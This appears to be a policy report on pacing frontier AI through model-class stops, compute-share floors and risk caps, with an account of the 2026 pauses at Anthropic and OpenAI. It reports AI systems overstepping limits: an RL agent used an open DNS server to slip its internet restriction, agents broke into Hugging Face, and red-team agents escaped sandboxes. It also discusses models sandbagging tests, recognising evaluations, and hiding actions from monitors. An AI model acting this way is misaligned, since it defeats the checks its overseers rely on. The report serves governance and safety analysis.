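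The value of a safety case also depends on who judges it. The AI Futures Project sees advantages in rules based on such assessments. If a laboratory catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, for example, withdrawing that model until there is a remedy makes more sense than a general slowdown. But the group also expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and in December Lifland referred readers to one of the group's posts, which argues that such rules are not the right way to pace AI at present.

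Another weakness of company policies is that the company can change them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. Amodei wants the rules set in law. In June he asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He opposes a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei and OpenAI have an obvious financial interest in this position, since it lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep selling what they have already built. Their arguments therefore need careful checking, though the 2023 signatories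 reached a similar position when many of them had no such interest.

### Rivals and the American lead

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help develop the means to pace AI development. The letter, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A laboratory that holds back a model risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, but shutting down the whole fleet loses it customers immediately, some of them permanently.

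The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could halt for about a year before China caught up. That is longer than the American lead, which it puts at about 4 to 8 months, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and a halt would cut off the supply of new ones. Amodei gives a similar figure for the lead, rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

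If the gap closed evenly over that year, each month of an American halt would shorten the lead by between a third and two thirds of a month. A six-week halt would shorten it by two to four weeks, and a three-month halt by one to two months.

The AI Futures Project uses these estimates to defend pacing within the United States against opponents of any stop, who often cite the Chinese threat. It argues that a year is enough time to reduce the risk substantially, and that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Since American companies cannot yet protect their models from a hostile state, racing ahead might also just give China better models to steal. The group thinks domestic pacing can provide a year or so of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

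These figures support a narrow stop less than they first appear to. A country's lead depends on its best models, and chips that serve customers do little to improve those. Halting all frontier work would therefore reduce the lead about as much as shutting down the entire fleet. The shutdown would also reduce revenue, making it harder for a laboratory to buy chips and resume work later. Stopping only Q's class preserves more of the lead if the laboratory uses the freed racks to develop another frontier model, which is what supporters of a fleet-wide stop object to. The competition argument gives a government a good reason to let a laboratory keep serving customers, but a much weaker reason to exempt Q's successor from the order.

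### Who draws the boundary

The weakest point in the case for a class stop is the definition of the class. Developers know their own models far better than any regulator does, and they help decide what counts as a new one. A laboratory ordered to halt Q could rename the successor, or split the work among several specialised models, each below the compute threshold, and write software that passes every task to the right one. It could also distil Q into a smaller model that keeps most of the dangerous ability.

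The best reply is to define the class by measured ability and to include every model derived from a restricted one, whether by fine-tuning, merging or training on its outputs. An order could presume that derived models belong to the class until tests show otherwise. A harmless customer-service model distilled from a restricted model could then go back into use after passing.

| What the laboratory does | Class defined by name | Class defined by training compute | Class defined by ability, with derived models |
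|---|---|---|---|
| Renames Q's successor | Escapes | Covered if above the threshold | Covered once tests show the ability, or at once if derived from Q |
| Splits the work among several smaller models | Escapes if the names are new | Escapes | Covered if testers examine the models working together |
| Distils Q into a small model | Escapes if the name is new | Escapes, unless Q's compute counts too | Covered from the start |
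| Runs small experiments for a successor that does not exist yet | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes, unless the experiments use Q or its outputs |

Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its 2026 proposal for federal law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder, the company wants to eventually replace the compute test with a capability test, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

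Someone then has to choose the measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and a laboratory can track it throughout a training run.

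But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Missing those improvements matters in a case like Q's, where the regulator is worried about an RL run, because RL can make a model much better at long tasks such as breaking into a network without making it much better at predicting text. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI published, which come from its own internal code.

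Direct tests of dangerous abilities measure what concerns the regulator more closely, but models can underperform on them. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might deliberately train a model to do badly. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. 80,000 Hours reports that safety testers found Astra could recognise tests around half the time. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, so a cautious regulator would set the boundary some way below the level of ability it considers dangerous.

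A class that includes derived models should arguably also cover the work Q does on its successors. Q might write the code for the next model without that model inheriting Q's parameters or training on its outputs. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work is exempt. Evaluators inside the company, with access much like an employee's, could check those decisions, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators.

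Most of the 35 racks that run experiments for Q's successor could stay on, even with honest tests and a broad definition of derived models. An experiment on a small, harmless model falls outside the class, but the laboratory can still learn from it how to build a dangerous model. A cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research would cover such experiments, whichever model they serve. Lifland favours caps of this kind over rules that block models at capability thresholds. He also expects that any decision to block a model will involve contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment.

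## Rules on compute shares and on the company as a whole

Under a cap on research compute, a company can reallocate its chips instead of turning them off, but the government decides how much of the fleet each kind of work may use. The usual tool is an allocation floor, a rule that a minimum share of a company's compute must go to a named use. If 70% of the racks must be used to serve customers, at most 30% can be used for anything else, whether the company calls that work Q, Q's successor or an experiment.

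In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for pacing American companies, drafted in about a week after the open letter from frontier AI employees. The government could temporarily require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, set lasting minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research, restrict which models may assist AI research, or cap each company's assessed risk. The Project would start with the simplest rule and work towards better rules that are harder to run well. It would use either the minimum shares or the restriction on research models, not both.

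### Everything to customers

Under the simplest rule, a company would have to use 100% of its compute for external inference. The hypothetical laboratory with 100 racks would take 66 off research and internal work and offer them to customers, and any rack without a customer would sit idle. The laboratory could not train a frontier model, and its staff could not use their own models to write code for the next one.

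Checking this takes little judgement, since the only question is whether an outside customer asked for the work. The Project's bans on training on customer logs and buying AI-generated data would apply here too, but they leave two bigger gaps. A company that expects the order can generate training data in advance and keep it until the halt ends. Its engineers can also keep reducing the computation needed for each answer. If they halved it during the halt, the same racks could run twice as many AI research assistants afterwards.

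A 100% floor also ends any safety research that needs chips. The Project would like to exempt this research, but it is hard to distinguish quickly from capability research. The Project therefore treats the rule as a stopgap until the government has a way to let training resume, and thinks it might be best to skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far off.

### The 70/25/5 split

The lasting version sets two minimum shares of compute. The Project suggests 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes or for outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, which includes training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The table applies this split to the hypothetical laboratory.

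| Use of the 100 racks | Before | Under 70/25/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 34 | 70 |
| Safety research | 6 | 25, published |
| Capability research | 60 | 5 |
| Capability gain from safety research, in racks | about 1 | 5 |
| Effective capability research | about 61 | 10 |

Some safety research makes models more capable, and the fourth row reflects the Project's assumption that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the fleet. At that rate, the laboratory's original six safety racks contributed about one rack's worth of capability research. Effective capability research therefore falls from about 61 racks to 10, or by 84%. Progress would probably fall by less, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

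The extra 5% is a guess, but the result does not depend much on it. If half the safety compute in fact advanced capabilities, the total would be 17.5 racks. If all of it did, the total would be 30, still half of what the laboratory had before. Most of the cut comes from the 70% floor, which is also the easier of the two to check. But the floor requires the laboratory to find customers for twice as many racks. Anthropic, whose customers wanted more than it could supply, might manage that, while a company with weaker demand would have to lower its prices or leave chips switched off.

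The publication rule is meant to spare auditors from judging the purpose of research. A company that used this compute for capability research would share the benefit with every competitor, so auditors would mainly have to confirm that it had published its code and results. But if the rule is too strict, researchers will keep their employer's best code out of their experiments for fear of leaking it, and the safety work will be less relevant to the models that matter. The Project would therefore begin with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do no harm even if all of it advanced capabilities. Companies could withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture, and the floor would rise once the arrangement was producing safety results and little else.

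Third-party auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check that they meet both floors, but commenters on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that companies can currently withdraw such access. The government would also measure the capabilities of internal models and raise the floors if progress was too fast.

In November, two of the Project's members revised the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which caps capability research and lets the company choose among other uses for the rest of its compute. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and other research and safeguard classifiers each rise from 4% to 11%. This is much looser than 70/25/5. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, a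 runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research systems. They call that "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to put a more durable regime in place.

A ceiling on capability research requires someone to decide which research counts, a problem that publication was meant to avoid. For the full version of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers a definition and describes a database in which the company logs each job's chip-hours, along with details such as the user, model and data. The paper argues that companies under pressure could defeat a simple version of these logs, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's compute, the error is larger than the entire 5% allowed for capability research under 70/25/5. With a 15% ceiling, the company could in practice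 use 21%, which would still be a large cut.

### Older models as research assistants

Under the AI Futures Project's alternative to floors, companies could train whatever they liked without reallocating compute, but only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. The hypothetical laboratory could keep all 60 racks on capability research and sell access to Q, but it could not let Q write the code for Q's successor until nine months after Q finished training. Amodei's waiting period is the same idea but lasts 60 to 90 days.

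The rule's effect is small while models contribute little to research and becomes large once they do most of it. Compared with floors, the rule would allow faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. The Project sees this as an advantage because the danger is greater at higher levels. It adds that people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to have little effect. The rule also delays when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

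Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research. The Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error, and would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research unless companies exploited the exemptions. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even this rule requires an audited account of the company's compute, because otherwise a laboratory could run Q on unmonitored chips. He thinks nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research, short of turning the chips off, requires the same account.

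One reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised two further difficulties. Capabilities would build up for nine months without real-world feedback on whether the models behaved as intended, and it is hard to say when training ends. If every small update restarts the nine-month period, a company that repairs a model's safeguards must wait another nine months. If updates do not count, the company can declare a mediocre model finished and improve it later. The lack of feedback seems the lesser worry, because the rule lets companies release a model to the public before using it for their own research. The lack of a clear definition of finished training is a real gap. It resembles the boundary problem with model classes, except that it depends on when a company says training ended rather than on what it calls the model.

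### A cap on risk

Under the Project's preferred long-term regime, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit. The regime has no rule about chips, so the laboratory could put all 100 racks on Q's successor if the assessors found its precautions good enough.

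In the Project's example, AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces that to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the Project puts the corresponding limit at roughly 1% per company per month. If the risks are independent, the total is

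total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

where r is the monthly risk at each company, n the number of companies and m the number of months. Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months give 42%. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would allow 60%. A regulator would therefore have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer, or the slowdown could raise the total risk it permits. The Project itself calls the 1% enormously high, and compares it with American aviation rules that allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

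The Project prefers a risk cap to floors because a constant share provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. A risk cap would let companies move quickly during that period and slow them later, when AI systems could also help more with safety research. It would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, is also most interested in a risk cap, though he likes the idea of a minimum for safety compute too.

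But the cap depends on skilled assessors, who may not exist yet, and it may do little for research whose benefits are years away. The Project also warns that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Bias in an assessor's judgement is hard to prove, whereas a company that secretly spends 20% of its compute on capability research under a 5% limit has plainly broken the rule. Because people disagree so much about the size of these risks, the floors look like the safer rule to start with, despite their worse timing.

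### When the rules would start

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but all favour a moderate trial, such as a safety floor of 5 to 20%.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that the government and companies agree in advance which automated research activities would be too dangerous. If a company crosses one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies this step yet, and it wants any plan to keep AI companies commercially viable. The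 proposal has almost no downside if the danger never appears, but it works only if someone notices in time that a company has reached a threshold. IFP warns that an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning.

A trigger can also be deliberately set too late. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd admits to simplifying by assuming that danger doubles every five points. On that assumption, the commitment would begin when models were about 150 times as dangerous as Astra. ptd agrees that this is not enough but defends it as a precedent that companies might accept.

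One of the AI Futures Project's readers disputed that the government could act with almost no preparation. He noted that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that the Defense Production Act's allocation power exists to make factories produce more, not less. He estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the first estimate is closer, a government that waits for a trigger before drafting a rule will probably not have one in place by the forecast dates.

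### Who pays for the safety share

Publication gives a company less reason to pass off capability research as safety work, but some research is both. Research on getting models to follow instructions, for example, makes them safer and more useful, and publishing it makes it available to competitors abroad.

The overlap also affects whether a government should fix the floor in advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the service customers lose and the delay to each capability milestone. Moving compute from customers to safety research adds to safety knowledge without delaying the milestones. Moving it from capability research also delays the milestones, which gives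 safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each one, but society then spends longer exposed to each level of danger and customers wait longer for better models.

In Gan's baseline, taking safety compute from customers, with most of the effort early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. This is evidence against 70/25/5, which doubles the customers' share and draws all the reallocated compute from capability research. The model limits how long any milestone can slip, which weakens this evidence, because the results can't show what a rule designed to cause a long delay would achieve. Gan also finds that committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works does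 little harm, unless safety work advances capabilities. The Project assumes that it does, which supports its plan to start with a small floor and adjust it.

### A fixed share of a growing fleet

A percentage says nothing about the total. The compute available for capability research is simply

capability compute = share × fleet

Under 70/25/5, effective capability research is 10% of the fleet. The hypothetical laboratory would therefore have to grow from 100 racks to about 610 to regain the 61 research racks it had before the rule. If the fleet doubles every year, that takes a little over two and a half years, and income from the racks that serve customers helps to pay for the growth. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the laboratory would regain its old research power in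 about a year. That estimate comes from a period of unrestricted research, so progress under the floors would presumably be slower.

The Project replies that the government should measure capabilities and adjust the shares. To hold capability research at five racks, the share would have to fall from 5% of a 100-rack fleet to 2.5% at 200 racks and 1.25% at 400. At some point it would be simpler to set the limit in chips or FLOP, and the Project lists absolute limits and control of the chip supply among its alternatives. An absolute limit would also treat companies more evenly in one respect, since a 5% share allows a company with ten times the fleet to do ten times as much research. But an absolute limit would also need frequent revision as methods improved.

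### Duties attached to the developer

Floors apply to a company's whole fleet, so they need a legal definition of the companies they cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should generally use entity-based regulation, in which a developer's own characteristics bring it under the law and its duties extend to the risks of everything it does at the frontier. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic spent about $1 billion a month on research and internal compute alone in the first half of 2026.

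Once the law covers a company, the company cannot take work outside it by moving chips from Q to another model, or by renaming Q's successor, splitting it into several small models or distilling it. The law also covers small experiments for a model that does not exist yet, which fall outside a model class defined by ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the boundaries around models will become harder to defend. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a 10^26 FLOP threshold. That same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the smaller o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training had almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to cover it. Lawmakers who count training compute must also decide whether to include failed runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If a covered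 model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the law should cover the new model.

Some dangers come from combinations of models. A developer might have one highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but not if they worked together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

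For disclosure, they would have a company report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or runs. The company might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whether it involved a new model, a change to an old one or a new kind of training. They do not propose a stop, but the same wording would work for one. A regulator could order the laboratory to suspend all work likely to produce a large gain in capability. It would not need to say where Q ends and its successor begins, but it would still have to say which work is likely to produce such a gain.

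A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators in banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers, such a split would be hard to hide. Leasing the freed racks to an unrelated company is a more serious gap. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1 billion buys enough chip time for three to six training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a tenant could do at least one such run while staying well below the trigger. A law could partly close this gap by counting leased chips as part of the owner's fleet. It would not cover independent companies behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread that far.

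### Whether company-wide duties would stop anything

A rule that covers the whole company does not by itself stop any work. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what duties such a rule would impose. A light version would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest example they mention is the regime for nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. If the law required only disclosure, the hypothetical laboratory could move all 25 racks from Q's class to Q's successor the same afternoon, as long as it reported the decision.

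Experience so far gives some reason to expect the light end of the range. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, its summary of minimum conditions, that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risk. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

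Supporters of entity-based rules can reply that deciding which companies a rule covers is separate from deciding what they must do. The $1 billion test could bring a company under a 70/25/5 split as easily as under a reporting rule, and floors make more sense for a company than for a model, because only a company has a fleet to divide. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would let a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body supervised by a government agency, write the rules. These would legally bind every frontier developer, and companies could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Such a body might set and revise compute shares faster than Congress could, but it would have to impose them on its own members.

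## What happened to the compute in the stops of 2026

Allocation floors and risk caps are still proposals, but a government and two laboratories have already tried stopping work on particular models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models. OpenAI paused parts of its research in August and again, more broadly, in September. In the autumn, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models. None of these stops switched off a whole fleet, so they are rough trials of the model-class pause. The companies explained fairly clearly what they had stopped but said much less about what they used the chips for instead.

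### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, shortly after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls for such a purpose. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee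 that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter restricted who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company would have needed to know every user's nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. All other Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

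Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which in this case meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. This is the company's own account of an order against it, and it also complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

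As Anthropic described it, the order restricted access and did not mention training. On those terms, the company could have kept training both models and let its American employees use them for research. It did not say in its statement whether it would do either.

Anthropic also did not disclose what happened to the chips that had been serving the two models. The company spent at most $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of the year, or about $13 million a day. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accounted for a quarter of that, the order freed very roughly $60 million worth of chip time over 18 days. Anthropic most likely used it to run Opus 4.8 and other older models, because customers who lost Fable 5 still had work to do and the company was already short of capacity. But this is a guess based on the company's incentives, and it could just as well have lent the chips to its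 researchers.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. According to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026), the company also announced that Fable 5 would fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A customer who asked for Fable 5 could therefore get an answer from an older model. Such substitution seems easy for a laboratory that serves several models, which helps explain why a class stop on inference costs so much less than turning the service off.

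### OpenAI's August measures

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the breach, might have reached the "critical" level for cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that a model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own.

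OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the company's response on 18 August, describes several overlapping restrictions, although the response is often called a two-week pause. Straight after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI halted inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed off until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.

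The two-week pause applied to RL on models "intended for deployment", so RL on a model that OpenAI meant to keep for research fell outside it unless another restriction applied. OpenAI did not say how much of that training it was doing. It confirmed that smaller training runs went ahead, and wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

The case for fleet-wide stops depends on nobody being able to tell which work is dangerous, yet OpenAI sorted its own workloads within weeks in its workload-by-workload review. It knew what each job was for, however, and had no reason to deceive itself. An inspector would lack that knowledge and might be deceived by the company.

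OpenAI gave safety work priority in the move to secure environments, but this decided only the order in which work got scarce capacity. OpenAI gave no figures for how many chips the safety work received or how long everyone else waited.

OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier RL runs, so the wider coverage it now required took extra compute. According to the August post, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the workloads it covers, though the amount varies widely between them. The post gives no other figures about compute.

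That is much less than 20% of the fleet:

monitoring's share of the fleet = 0.2 × monitored inference's share of the fleet

In the hypothetical laboratory, 25 of the 100 racks are used for Q's model class. If they spend four-fifths of their time running models, which is plausible when most of the work is RL and testing, they do 20 racks' worth of inference and need another 4 racks for monitoring. The laboratory has to take those 4 racks from other uses and keep them on monitoring after the stop ends. A stop that introduces a lasting monitoring rule can therefore reduce the compute available for capability research for much longer than two weeks.

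OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the compute cost of investigating the Hugging Face breach at $4 million to $15 million. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour, that buys 1.3 million to 10 million H100-hours, which OpenAI's whole fleet could supply in less than six hours. An RL programme that used only 5% of the fleet would use about 29 million H100-hours in two weeks. The investigation therefore probably used only a small part of the compute the pause freed, and OpenAI did not say where the rest went.

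### OpenAI's broader stop in September

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When that failed, it found that the server that looks up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, and that the agent then sent 18 more questions.

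OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This pause was considerably wider than the August one because it covered evaluations and internal inference as well as RL, and applied whether or not OpenAI meant to release the model. In early September, OpenAI had reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Much of that work presumably needs tools, because an agent can't run an experiment without them. If OpenAI's staff relied on its most capable models for that work, the pause also slowed their research on weaker models, even though training those models was still allowed.

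Service to customers seems to have continued. When OpenAI announced the end of the stop, it wrote that it had resumed RL training and "internal inference of our frontier models" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). It would have had no reason to specify internal inference if customers had lost access too. OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also distinguishes the research settings the company was securing from those in which customers use released models.

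This stop provides the clearest evidence of what a laboratory did with compute during a pause. OpenAI had made the restart conditional on closing the gap and on more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It used its strongest models as the attackers, in what the post's summary calls "high-compute red-teaming". The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. The stop must have exempted this work, since it involved the kind of model and tool use that OpenAI had otherwise paused. News reports of the post give no figure for the chips used, so the red-teaming may have occupied a large part of the paused capacity or very little of it.

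Training resumed on 1 October. By OpenAI's count, this was 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause started on the day of the incident. OpenAI extended the pause to other work only after stopping the first run, so some of that work may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model at the centre of the incident, although the scoring system in that run had correctly penalised what the agent did. This permanently freed the chips assigned to that model, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it used them afterwards.

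In August, OpenAI announced that it would expect staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The September run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was top-priority, that was about five times as long as the rule allowed.

In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, which was separate from the September stop. Agents could have used one of the vulnerabilities to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes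 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Anthropic's summer pause and delayed training run

On 14 August, a few days before OpenAI announced its measures, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

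An RL environment is a set of tasks and the simulated setting in which a model attempts them. Removing some environments does not necessarily free any chips, because a laboratory can take the hacking tasks out of a run and have the same model practise mathematics on the same machines. If Anthropic did this, the compute stayed with the same model and only the skills it practised changed. That may be what a regulator wants if the danger is specific to hacking, but it is much less useful if the worry is general ability, which the mathematics tasks may improve just as well.

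The autumn delay was larger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the main reasons were to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic might extend the delay and that smaller-scale research was continuing.

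The delay covered one planned run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay did not apply to all of Anthropic's research and development, and customers kept their existing models. Customers also got Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, but the company held back some newer models from general release until it had better classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse.

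Tech Trenches doubts how much the announcement means, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. But the blog also found the best evidence that the delay was real. In its prospectus, filed five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Misleading investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus does not show whether the new date had much effect on how the company used its chips.

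When OpenAI paused its RL runs, the chips they were using fell idle or moved to other jobs. Anthropic postponed pretraining that it had planned to start in November, so it could leave the chips on their existing work. At its rate of spending in the first half of the year, Anthropic uses about $2.1 billion of compute in six weeks. If final training runs take 6 to 15% of that, the range that Denain and Wu's comparison suggests, the postponed work was worth roughly $125 million to $310 million. Anthropic's spending has probably grown since then, which would make the true figure higher.

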